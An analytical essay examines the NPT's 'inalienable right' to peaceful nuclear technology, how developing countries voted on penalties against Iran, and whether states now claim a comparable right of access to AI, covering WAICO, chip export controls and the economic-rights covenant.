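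The group also claimed a "sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle". Britain's delegate disagreed, saying that the NPT confers no standalone right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, according to a United Nations transcript. The group wants states to decide on any international fuel scheme by consensus, which would let a single country block it. This would protect countries from the kind of pressure that many suspected lay behind President Bush's 2004 fuel offer.

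The Non-Aligned Movement has hardened its language. In *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019), it warned that any measure aimed at hampering the right, "fully or partly", would upset the balance of the treaty. In a 2025 paper with almost the same title, it repeated the warning and extended it to any attempt to attach conditions. It also said that Article IV leaves no room for conditions on peaceful use by non-nuclear-weapon states, a statement that, read on its own, would protect even a proven violator.

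Elsewhere in the 2025 paper, however, the group accepts conditions. It quotes the requirement that peaceful use conform with Articles I and II. It also wants suppliers to insist on full IAEA safeguards, and on a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, before agreeing to any new supply. It asks governments to lift restrictions incompatible with the NPT, which implies that some are compatible. So the group probably means that nobody may add conditions to those already in the treaty. Indonesia was less careful in one passage of its speech, where it called on the conference to reject "any restrictions" on peaceful exchange.

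The group also accepts the IAEA as the judge of compliance. Indonesia called the agency the "sole competent authority" for verifying safeguards and expressed full confidence in its impartiality. In the Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025), the group insists that inspectors must first report any noncompliance as a factual finding, and it calls for strict observance of Article XII of the IAEA Statute. Article XII also contains the Board's penalties, such as suspending assistance, so a government that demands strict observance of the article can hardly reject them.

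This acceptance has limits. The group regards the basic comprehensive safeguards agreement as the standard and opposes turning voluntary measures into legal obligations, so it would not let suppliers require an Additional Protocol as a condition of trade. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Verification* (2025) asks states to lift restrictions on nuclear transfers to any party that has a comprehensive agreement. Iran proposed the same test in 2024. The problem with this test is that a state can have an agreement in force and still break it. In these papers, the group does not explain what a supplier should do after the IAEA Board has found a violation.

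That silence is weak evidence of what the members think. The group decides by consensus and Iran is a member, so it could hardly have endorsed penalties on Iran, whatever the other members wanted. In their 2012 study of the movement's nuclear diplomacy, William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova stressed how much the members differ despite their common text, and how much a few active delegations shape that text.

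The group thinks that states that have not accepted the NPT's duties should lose access to nuclear trade. In the papers, it demands a complete ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty, "without exception or further delay". The ban would apply to Israel, but also to India and Pakistan, which belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. The group is annoyed that suppliers made an exception for India.

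### Countries that signed two different papers

In March 2026 another group, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, sent its own proposals to the review conference. Its twelve members include Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan, as well as Chile, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the UAE are also full members of the Non-Aligned Movement, and Mexico is an observer.

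The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) differ from the Non-Aligned papers on almost every disputed point. The initiative wanted the conference to reaffirm the inalienable right in conformity with Articles I, II *and III*, which makes the right depend on safeguards. It treated the Additional Protocol as part of the verification standard. It also proposed a penalty, under which exporters would make buyers agree in advance to return nuclear material and equipment on demand if the IAEA Board finds the buyers in noncompliance.

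The proposed penalty is fairly modest, since the initiative only encourages exporters to adopt it and it covers only what a particular supplier has sold. But it would still take nuclear technology away from a violator. Nigeria, Chile and the Philippines endorsed it in the same document that called the right to peaceful nuclear technology inalienable, so these governments, at least, saw no contradiction between the two. They also complained there that progress on disarmament was inadequate, so they had not simply adopted the nuclear powers' outlook.

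The initiative isn't a fair sample of the developing world. Japan and Australia founded it, and the Philippines is an American ally. But four governments supported both sets of papers within about a year, so a bloc statement may not reflect each member's settled view.

### How developing countries voted on Iran

Voting on an actual penalty is harder for a government than joining a statement, because it has to offend someone. The table lists the main votes on Iran in the IAEA Board and the Security Council. It counts Singapore and Turkey, but not China, as developing members.

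| Date and body | Decision | For–against–abstaining | How developing members voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2005, Board | Finding of noncompliance | 22–1–12 | Six for, including India, Ghana and Peru. Venezuela against. Ten abstained, including Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. |
| Feb 2006, Board | Report to the Security Council | 27–3–5 | Ten for, including Brazil, Egypt, India and Sri Lanka. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela against. Algeria, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa abstained. |
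| July 2006, Council | Order to suspend enrichment (resolution 1696) | 14–1–0 | All for except Qatar, against. |
| Dec 2006, Council | First sanctions (1737) | 15–0–0 | All for. |
| March 2007, Council | More sanctions (1747) | 15–0–0 | All for, including Indonesia, Qatar and South Africa. |
| March 2008, Council | More sanctions (1803) | 14–0–1 | All for except Indonesia, which abstained. |
| June 2010, Council | Strongest sanctions (1929) | 12–2–1 | Gabon, Mexico, Nigeria and Uganda for. Brazil and Turkey against. Lebanon abstained. |
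| June 2025, Board | Second finding of noncompliance | 19–3–11 | A few for, including Argentina. Burkina Faso against. Most abstained, including Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia and South Africa. |
| Sept 2025, Council | Draft to keep sanctions lifted (failed) | 4–9–2 | Algeria and Pakistan for. Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia against. Guyana abstained. |

Developing members cast 27 votes on the four resolutions that imposed sanctions between 2006 and 2010, with 23 in favor, two against, and two abstentions. These votes suggest that developing countries do not regard such penalties as illegitimate in principle.

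The few governments that resisted mostly gave reasons other than a right to nuclear technology. Qatar objected in July 2006 to the timing, because a war was under way in Lebanon. Brazil and Turkey voted against the 2010 sanctions because they thought sanctions would wreck a deal they had made with Iran three weeks earlier, in which Iran agreed to send some of its enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for reactor fuel. Theirs is the strongest example of resistance based on rights, since the declaration they signed with Iran opened by affirming a right to the fuel cycle, including enrichment. But Brazil put the sanctions into its own law that August. It may have done so because it saw the decision as legitimate, or just to avoid trouble.

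Iran's conduct seems to have affected the votes. Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen abstained in September 2005. Iran then broke IAEA seals and resumed work on enrichment, and in February 2006 all three countries voted to report it.

The June 2025 vote by the IAEA's Board is the best evidence that developing countries do reject penalties. The agency's director general had reported that Iran was failing to explain undeclared nuclear material, so the Board was following roughly the procedure that the Non-Aligned group asks for. Most developing members still did not support the finding against Iran. However, only Burkina Faso among them voted against it, and an abstention could reflect doubt about either the penalty or the timing, since many governments feared, rightly, that war was close.

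### What the votes cannot show

Support among developing members rose and fell with support from Russia and China. Both countries abstained in September 2005, voted against Iran from 2006 to 2010, and opposed the finding in 2025. Smaller states may have wanted protection from an angry great power, or they may have taken agreement among rivals as a sign that the case was sound, and the vote totals are consistent with both explanations.

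Some governments also voted under pressure. In January 2006 the American ambassador to India, David Mulford, warned publicly that the planned nuclear agreement between the two countries would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India did vote against Iran, and Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official at the time, later said that India's votes had been coerced. The votes are therefore very weak evidence of whether India thought the penalty fair.

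Egypt supported the February 2006 resolution after the sponsors accepted a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which everyone understood to mean Israel. South Africa, Indonesia and Qatar proposed changes to the March 2007 sanctions resolution before voting for it. South Africa asked for a 90-day pause in the sanctions but didn't get it. All four countries were willing to penalise Iran, but in return some of them wanted a reference to Israel, which had never joined the treaty.

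Bloc discipline has the opposite effect. A Non-Aligned member that privately thinks a penalty is fair may abstain because its neighbours do, or because it will need the group's votes on something else. So pressure from Washington probably makes support for penalties look stronger than it is, and solidarity within the group makes it look weaker, but nobody knows by how much.

Changes in the Board's membership also make its votes harder to compare over time. The decision to report Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 won four more votes than the finding of June 2025, even though the United States and Israel had bombed Iran's safeguarded plants in between. But 11 of the Board's 22 elected seats change hands every year, so some of the increase may come from different countries voting. The increase does not by itself show that the attacks left governments' support for penalties intact.

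A country may also comply with sanctions that it considers illegitimate. When the United States restored its own sanctions on Iran in 2018, India's foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj, said that India followed UN sanctions and not those of individual countries. A year later India stopped buying Iranian oil, because Washington had ended the waiver that let it do so without penalty. The Non-Aligned group's papers make the same distinction between UN and American sanctions, which suggests that at least this part of the group's position reflects what members believe.

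### The quarrel over a ceremonial post

The 2026 review conference began with an argument over whether Iran could be one of its vice-presidents. The Non-Aligned Movement had nominated Iran, according to the Indian analyst Sethi (2026) in *Iran At NPT RevCon 2026*. The 35 vice-presidencies carried some prestige but no executive authority. The United States objected that a violator of the treaty should not hold office.

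The UAE sided with the United States against Iran, its own group's nominee. It complained that Iran had failed to cooperate with the IAEA, but also that Iran had attacked its neighbours since the war began in February. WILPF reports that the American delegation apparently wanted to demand a vote, which might have stopped the conference before it began. Other delegations talked it out of doing so, and the objectors settled for dissociating themselves from the election. Iran replied that nuclear-armed states had failed for decades to give up their arsenals and were in no position to accuse others.

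The UAE's stand shows that a developing country can publicly reject Iran's claim to equal treatment, but it doesn't show much about penalties in general, because the UAE was one of the neighbours the complaint concerned. The group's nomination doesn't prove that its members thought Iran was innocent, because regional and political groups fill these posts by custom and the NPT has no rule disqualifying violators.

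The Chemical Weapons Convention does contain such a rule, which lets its parties restrict or suspend the "rights and privileges" of a member that fails to correct a violation. In April 2021, after investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force dropped chemical weapons on a town, the parties suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office. The decision passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Western states and their allies could not have supplied that majority by themselves. A rule agreed in advance and an independent finding were enough for many developing countries to suspend something the treaty calls a right. But more than a third of the states that voted or abstained did not support the decision, so a good procedure does not remove political loyalties.

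By the end of the NPT conference, Iran's most visible partners were Russia and China, both nuclear-weapon states. The three countries blocked the text when the president asked delegates to agree at least on how to improve the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The Non-Aligned group as a whole did not join them.

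### Do objections follow the word or the inequality?

Article IV describes the right in the same terms for every party. If the word "right" caused the objections, developing countries should have objected about equally whichever party lost access, but their objections have varied by party. The Security Council unanimously passed all its sanctions resolutions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes between 2006 and 2017, so no developing country on the Council voted against one or abstained. North Korea had announced that it was leaving the NPT, but the parties have never agreed that its withdrawal took effect. In May 2026, UNODA listed a joint statement on North Korea that 86 parties had endorsed, well over the number of Western states and their allies.

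The case against Syria drew far less support. In June 2011 the IAEA Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in noncompliance over a suspected secret reactor and report it to the Security Council. Israel, which is outside the NPT, had bombed the building in 2007. This gave delegates who resented unequal treatment an obvious reason to hesitate. But the bombing had destroyed much of the evidence, whereas North Korea had tested nuclear weapons and announced the tests publicly. Russia and China also voted against reporting Syria.

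The comparison strongly suggests that the word alone is not enough to cause objections. It gives weaker support to the inequality explanation, because cases without double standards also tend to have strong evidence and united great powers.

Governments' statements about fairness are more direct. WILPF lists more than fifty delegations, besides the Non-Aligned and other groups, that complained at the 2026 conference that nuclear-armed states had failed to disarm. WILPF campaigns for disarmament and had good reason to highlight these complaints, but the list is too long to dismiss. Brazil's delegate said that the treaty had reached "a critical point of imbalance and selectivity". UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) quotes a warning that nuclear-weapon states are "simply wrong" to assume that others will keep their non-proliferation promises while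 disarmament stalls. *A Broken Bargain*, by the British think tank BASIC, similarly argues that parties now treat the treaty's duties as separate, though they were meant to be reciprocal.

The Non-Aligned papers contain the same complaints. The group wants the nuclear-weapon states to accept the same full safeguards as everyone else. It calls attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a grave violation of international law. It used almost the same words in 2019, six years before the strikes on Iran, so it did not invent this position to help Tehran.

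Delegates could also see unequal treatment in the conference drafts. Sethi and Samudra (2026) followed a passage on nuclear sharing, the practice by which the United States stations nuclear weapons in allied countries. The president's third revision reduced it to a vague acknowledgement of "existing and evolving" arrangements, and the fourth removed it. Text on North Korea was likewise dropped after Russia objected. The passage naming Iran remained at the end, in brackets. Iran's conduct warranted the attention, but a delegate comparing the drafts could reasonably conclude that having a powerful ally was the best way to avoid criticism in them.

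Research on the nuclear order broadly supports this reading. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in 2013 that many non-nuclear-weapon states are reluctant to accept new obligations because they regard the regime as unfair. Harald Müller, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, has long interpreted disputes among NPT parties as conflicts between rival ideas of justice, which powerful states cannot settle by insisting on the rules. His colleague Franceschini (2012) predicted that some divisions over Article IV would grow unless the parties found a new consensus. The tougher wording of the 2025 paper suggests he was right.

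A sceptic would say that governments talk about justice because it sounds better than talking about interests. Jeffrey Knopf tested part of this claim in a 2012 article on whether disarmament by the nuclear powers makes other states more helpful on non-proliferation. He concluded that it probably does, though often only modestly. Security and trade matter too, and a government that complains about slow disarmament at the treaty's five-yearly reviews may still vote for sanctions soon afterwards.

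Studies of procedural fairness help explain how both can be true. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts. He found that people were more willing to accept a decision, even one that went against them, if they thought the authorities had treated them fairly and heard them out. His findings may not fully apply to states, which also weigh interests such as oil prices. But the Non-Aligned group's demands closely resemble Tyler's criteria. The group wants a neutral body to establish the facts, the same rules for everyone, and a say for those affected.

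The word "right" still matters because it lets states object on legal grounds, not just complain of unfairness or bad policy. In its 2026 statement, the Non-Aligned Movement says that unilateral restrictions on nuclear trade "seriously hamper" developing countries in exercising their inalienable rights and are inconsistent with the treaty. Article IV also grants the right "without discrimination", so a government that resents the treatment of India or Israel can make a legal claim. If the treaty offered nuclear cooperation as a privilege, the same government would probably be just as resentful but have a weaker legal argument.

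A government can defend the right to peaceful nuclear technology and still vote to punish states that abuse it. Nigeria abstained on the finding against Iran in 2005 but voted for the harshest sanctions in 2010. In 2026 it belonged to both the group that wanted no restrictions on peaceful exchange and the group that would let suppliers take back their equipment. These votes can't show how much the treaty's text matters, because every NPT party operates under the same text.

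## Are states claiming a comparable right to AI?

Other arms treaties promise access to peaceful technology in different words, so they supply part of the comparison that is missing from the NPT alone. Developing countries have since argued for access to technology in general, and now to AI.

### Biology and chemistry

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, four years after the NPT. Its Article X applies the second paragraph of Article IV to biology almost word for word, but the negotiators left out the phrase "inalienable right".

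Leaving out the phrase did not prevent the complaints. Iran and other Non-Aligned countries object to the Australia Group, an informal group of suppliers that coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports, much as they object to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This gives some support to Goodman's view that the phrase has little practical effect. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Article X still contains the word "right", and the same governments are parties to both treaties and could have carried the argument from one to the other. It also can't show how states react to penalties, because the convention has no inspectors who could find a party in noncompliance. Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

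Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, gives parties the right to develop, produce, acquire, transfer and use chemicals, subject to the rest of the convention. Parties also agree not to maintain restrictions among themselves that would impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are incompatible with their obligations. This comes close to the claim against interference that the first paragraph of the NPT's Article IV lacks, although suppliers and buyers can disagree for decades about which restrictions are "incompatible".

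Western countries formed the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, some of them made with ingredients from Western companies. In August 1992, as negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention were ending, the group's members promised to review their export controls, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the convention. The group still maintains its control lists. Its members argue that the lists help them keep their promise under the convention never to help anyone make chemical weapons. Iraq's purchases are a strong argument for export controls, but Iran, which was attacked with the resulting weapons, is among the group's most persistent critics.

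The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can also suspend a violator's rights, as they did with Syria. The treaty's negotiators evidently saw no difficulty in including both this power and a broad right to peaceful chemistry.

### A right to peaceful technology in general

In 2021 China extended the argument beyond individual treaties by sponsoring a General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses "in the context of international security", covering all dual-use technology. The sponsors affirmed that all states have a right to take part in exchanging technology for peaceful purposes. They also complained of undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urged governments to drop restrictions that conflict with their obligations.

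The Assembly adopted the resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 21 abstentions. The states in favour were a majority of those voting but only about two-fifths of the UN's members, and most of the main Western suppliers voted against it. A follow-up in 2022 also divided the Assembly.

The suppliers objected that the text treated export controls as an obstacle to trade. In their view, controls make trade possible, because a company will sell a sensitive machine more readily if it has some assurance about where the machine will end up. They also thought these disputes belonged in the existing treaty bodies. China's own position was awkward, because it has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips.

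A deeper problem with generalising Article IV is that states would be asking suppliers for what the NPT offers without accepting the duties that its members took on in return. A state that claims a right to all peaceful technology has made no specific promise, and nobody inspects most of that technology. China could answer that its resolution leaves every existing non-proliferation obligation in place, but those obligations cover only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and, more loosely, missiles.

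### What the AI texts claim

There is no general AI treaty equivalent to the NPT, so governments have set out their claims mainly in declarations and resolutions. The table separates three things that these texts often conflate: a liberty to develop AI, a claim on other countries to share it, and a say in making the rules.

| Text | Liberty to develop AI | Claim on others to share | Say in the rules | Binding? |
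|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Asserted as an equal right | Calls for help to developing countries | Demanded | No. One government's proposal |
| General Assembly resolutions, March and July 2024 | Assumed | Encourage training, aid and a non-discriminatory market | Encouraged | No |
| BRICS leaders' statement on AI, July 2025 | Asserted as every country's right | Calls for wider access | Demanded, with the UN at the centre | No |
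| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Assumed | Lists areas for joint projects | Demanded | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Refers to national sovereignty | Takes note of a charter on access to AI resources | Calls for international cooperation | No |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Healthy development of AI is an aim | Wider access is an aim | Members take part in a new body | Yes, for its parties once in force |

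China's 2023 initiative contains the nearest equivalent to Article IV. It states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". States already have this right as a liberty, because no general treaty forbids them to develop AI. In the same text, China pursued a more practical aim by opposing "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a year after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. But refusing to sell chips to a state does not remove its liberty to develop AI, just as refusing to sell it centrifuges does not remove its liberty to develop peaceful nuclear energy.

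The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, made a similar claim in Rio de Janeiro in 2025. They described each country's right to benefit from AI, write its own regulations and build its own capabilities. The group includes India, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which have taken very different positions on Iran's nuclear programme. Governments can agree on a liberty more easily than on a claim-right because a liberty doesn't oblige them to provide anything to each other.

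The AI resolutions that passed most easily at the United Nations called for help and did not criticize export controls. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on building AI capacity in July. Both passed without a vote, and each country supported the other's. UN texts on technology usually call for its transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner refuse. So the United States could support China's AI resolution just three years after opposing China's resolution on peaceful uses.

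India's summit in February 2026 followed the same course. The New Delhi Declaration had 92 signatories by March, according to the South Centre, a research body set up by developing countries. It takes note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to promote access to basic AI resources. The South Centre calls the declaration's language "aspirational", probably without hostility, since it otherwise praises the summit warmly.

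One UN proposal includes a minimum for every country, which is unusual in this field. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In his 2025 report on the idea, as quoted by the South Centre, he wanted every country to secure "a minimum irreducible AI capacity". If states accepted that a country is entitled to such a minimum, they would recognise something like a claim-right. But the report was about voluntary financing, so no donor would be obliged to contribute.

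### The demand for a say

Governments now seem to ask for a voice in the rules at least as often as for the technology itself. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). At a Security Council session on AI, the Congolese foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She objected equally to giving them standards they had not helped to shape. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, feared dependence on both foreign technology and foreign rules.

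Guterres had made the same demand in Shanghai in July, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (UN News' *Guterres* (2026)). The complaint has some basis. A 2025 UN Trade and Development report, cited in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI*, found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were absent from the major discussions of AI governance. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that are open to a wider range of countries. The General Assembly approved the panel's forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, so there is little opposition in principle to a wider process. However, neither the panel nor the dialogue has authority over chip exporters.

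A country could get chips or other access to AI without a say in how AI is governed, or the reverse. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, an African-based research organisation, told CNA that a country can have access to AI and still hold "the lowest-value position in the global AI economy". It might supply minerals and cheap labour for labelling data but have no influence over the systems it depends on. A treaty that promised such a country only cheaper access to foreign models would not address most of Adams's complaint.

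Some governments also want a say in order to keep the rules light. At the Shanghai conference, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued that countries must first be able to seize the technology's opportunities, and that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). This is a claim to liberty, and a future AI treaty would challenge it much more than today's declarations do. Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up a weapon that most of them did not have, whereas a country that accepted limits on powerful AI might give up something it hoped to use for ordinary economic growth.

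### Xi's "historical injustice"

In his first keynote address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, on 17 July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, said that countries must help the Global South build capacity and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". He did not define the injustice, but analysts who spoke to CNA took him to mean a repeat of earlier technological revolutions, in which poor countries supplied resources and labour while others kept the wealth. They drew comparisons with colonial railways that ran from mines to ports and with patents that kept medicines unaffordable.

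"Injustice" is a stronger word than "inequality" because it implies that someone has wronged the disadvantaged country, which can then demand a remedy. If a country is poor because of bad luck, others may have reason to be generous, but they have not wronged it. Xi's wording suggests a claim of injustice, though he did not name who would owe the remedy. According to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, a report in the Italian newspaper La Verità, he also said that AI should be a "symphony" of international cooperation and not one country's solo effort. The report says he openly criticised American restrictions on exports of advanced chips, so the audience could infer which country he meant.

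China then made an offer that looked like aid. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional blocs in Africa and Southeast Asia, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training comes to about seven places a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN. China's state planning agency published an eight-point plan the same day that also covered access to computing power. This help may be useful, but China chose how much to give and can change the amount, so the offer does not recognise that developing countries have a claim on China.

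Chinese officials describe AI more generally as something to share. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, said in May 2026 that it must not become a "game" for a few wealthy countries, according to the state-run Global Times. In June another official rejected "technological monopolies" (China Daily). The best evidence that they mean it is China's many open-source models, which anyone can download and their makers cannot easily take back. But George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told CNA that China also gains users for its models by training people abroad. A country that turns to Chinese models and training to avoid depending on American AI may come to depend on Chinese AI instead.

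### The organisation in Shanghai

The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Ten were African and twelve Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and the others included Brazil, Russia and Serbia. No major Western democracy joined. By November, 38 countries had signed and China had become the first to ratify.

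*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is to work by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body, lists increasing access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's objectives. It lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds joint research.

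An aim of increasing access binds the organisation to a purpose, but it does not by itself oblige China or any other member to supply a given number of chips to anyone. That would require a duty as specific as those in Article III of the NPT, and there is no sign of one in the official description.

The ministry's three-paragraph summary does not mention members' rights or how members might lose them, but a summary that short could easily leave such terms out. A suspension clause like those of the IAEA and the United Nations would be normal. It would probably suspend only the benefits of membership, so a suspended member would still be free to develop AI at home and buy it from anyone willing to sell.

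The agreement's status in late November is slightly unclear. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian news report, gives 26 November 2026 as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the Russian government's decree accepting it, so the reporter may have confused the two.

Iran signed on 31 July, together with Brunei, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Its ambassador called for international mechanisms for equitable access to AI. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* stresses that participation carries no conditions tied to political systems or values. By then, Iran had been under restored UN sanctions for ten months, and the IAEA Board's finding against it still stood. Neither prevented it from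 becoming a founding member, which shows that Iran could find another forum in which to claim access to technology while it was under penalty elsewhere. Its membership does not show that WAICO would tolerate a state that broke rules on AI, because Iran's violations concerned nuclear safeguards and other members may have seen no reason to bring that dispute into WAICO.

Most members probably joined for practical reasons. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong estimated to CNA that Chinese AI products and infrastructure cost at least four or five times less than American ones. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a poor government. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* treats Brazil's membership as a hedge, since Brazil is also writing an AI law close to the European Union's and still wants Western technology and investment. Governments that sign both Chinese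 and Western texts, like those that signed two different papers at the NPT conference, are avoiding a commitment to one side.

### Does a duty to share already exist?

Some lawyers think developing countries need no new treaty because human rights law already obliges richer states to help them. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) argues that closing the gap in AI is a duty of international cooperation rather than charity. It relies on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties.

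Two provisions of the Covenant support them. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications and, in its last paragraph, the benefits of international cooperation in science. Article 2(1) commits each party to take steps towards the Covenant's rights, "individually and through international assistance and co-operation", to the maximum of its available resources. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant drew on both provisions in 2020, when it advised states to share the benefits of scientific progress with the international community, particularly developing countries.

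The argument's strong point is that a party to the Covenant cannot treat international cooperation in science as wholly optional, because it has undertaken to take steps. A rich country that did nothing to spread useful AI, and obstructed others who tried, would struggle to explain how it was keeping that undertaking.

It is much weaker as a claim to particular goods. The Covenant does not specify what a richer state must provide, or to whom, and its rights are to be realised "progressively". Effoduh and colleagues recognise this gap between principle and practice. They propose four tests of whether an arrangement is fair: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether countries build up their own capacity. They also suggest practical measures such as phased access to computing power. The tests are useful for comparing policies, but a government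 could not use them in court to claim chips. The duty is therefore much like the one in paragraph 2 of Article IV, where the state that owes help largely decides what form it takes.

Richer states have also denied that the duty is legal. In 2005 negotiations on a complaints procedure for the Covenant, Britain, Canada and France were among those that called international assistance an important moral obligation but not a legal entitlement. The United States, the most important supplier of AI chips, signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so it is not bound by the treaty. China ratified it in 2001, so the argument applies more directly to China than to the United States, its usual target.

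The fight over Covid-19 vaccines tested how far states accept such a duty. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that the World Trade Organization waive intellectual property rules on vaccines, medicines and other tools against the disease. Members did not agree until June 2022, and only to a narrower measure covering vaccine patents. If governments agreed to so little, and so slowly, during a pandemic, they are unlikely to accept that Article 15 already obliges them to share advanced AI.

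The Covenant also gives its rights to people, whereas Article IV gives its right to states. A government cannot simply claim its citizens' right to benefit from science as its own right to a data centre, particularly if it would use the data centre to watch them. A patient who needs an AI system to read her scans also keeps her claim under Article 15 when her government is penalised for breaking an agreement. The Covenant therefore makes a better case for exempting medicine and education from a cutoff than for forbidding cutoffs altogether.

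### Who decides now

In practice, exporting governments and companies decide who gets the best chips and models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have had almost unrestricted access. China, Russia, Iran and some others would have had none, and the rest would have faced caps on chip imports. The capped group included countries from both the global North and South, among them Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil.

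The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, and negotiated with individual countries instead. In November it approved sales to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, each for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. Many governments had disliked the caps, but the caps were public and a country could see which group it was in. Country-by-country deals may give a favoured buyer more chips, but other countries can't tell what would qualify them.

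Companies have similar freedom over models. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked access from China to the service developers use to build on its models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Neither company had to establish that a customer had broken a rule. Both can reasonably say that a private business may choose its customers, but that would do little to reassure a government that has built its public services on a foreign model.

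The security case for this discretion is serious. Advanced chips are general-purpose, and a cluster that designs medicines this year can train a system for cyberattacks the next. Once the chips have left, a seller cannot see what the buyer computes or be sure where the chips are. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, and the uncertainty in that estimate is itself a reason for caution. The risk may be greater still with the most capable models, because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can copy them without limit. The 2026 UN debate followed several safety breaches, and much of the worry came from developing countries themselves.

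Under these conditions, a supplier that waited for proof of misuse would usually act too late. AI suppliers therefore have a better argument for acting before such proof than nuclear suppliers have for most of their exports, because IAEA inspectors can account for declared nuclear material after a sale.

The argument justifies refusing risky sales, but not every use that governments make of the power to refuse. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 was much more advanced than any chip the United States had previously let Nvidia sell there. Perhaps officials had concluded that the chip was no longer dangerous, or that Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. But if a sale threatens national security, taking a share of the revenue does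 not make it safe, and other countries could fairly conclude that access depended partly on payment.

China has behaved similarly with the materials it controls, and its leaders could also restrict its AI exports. Openness has suited China so far because it is trying to win users from the United States, which is ahead. Analysts quoted by CNA already doubt how long the open-source approach will last, and the declarations of 2023 to 2026 do not oblige China to continue it.

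A developing country that wants nuclear fuel can at least invite the IAEA to inspect its programme and show other suppliers the result. No equivalent body exists for advanced chips, so a country that wants them has to satisfy the seller and has nobody to appeal to if the seller refuses.

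## How do proposed AI agreements word their benefits?

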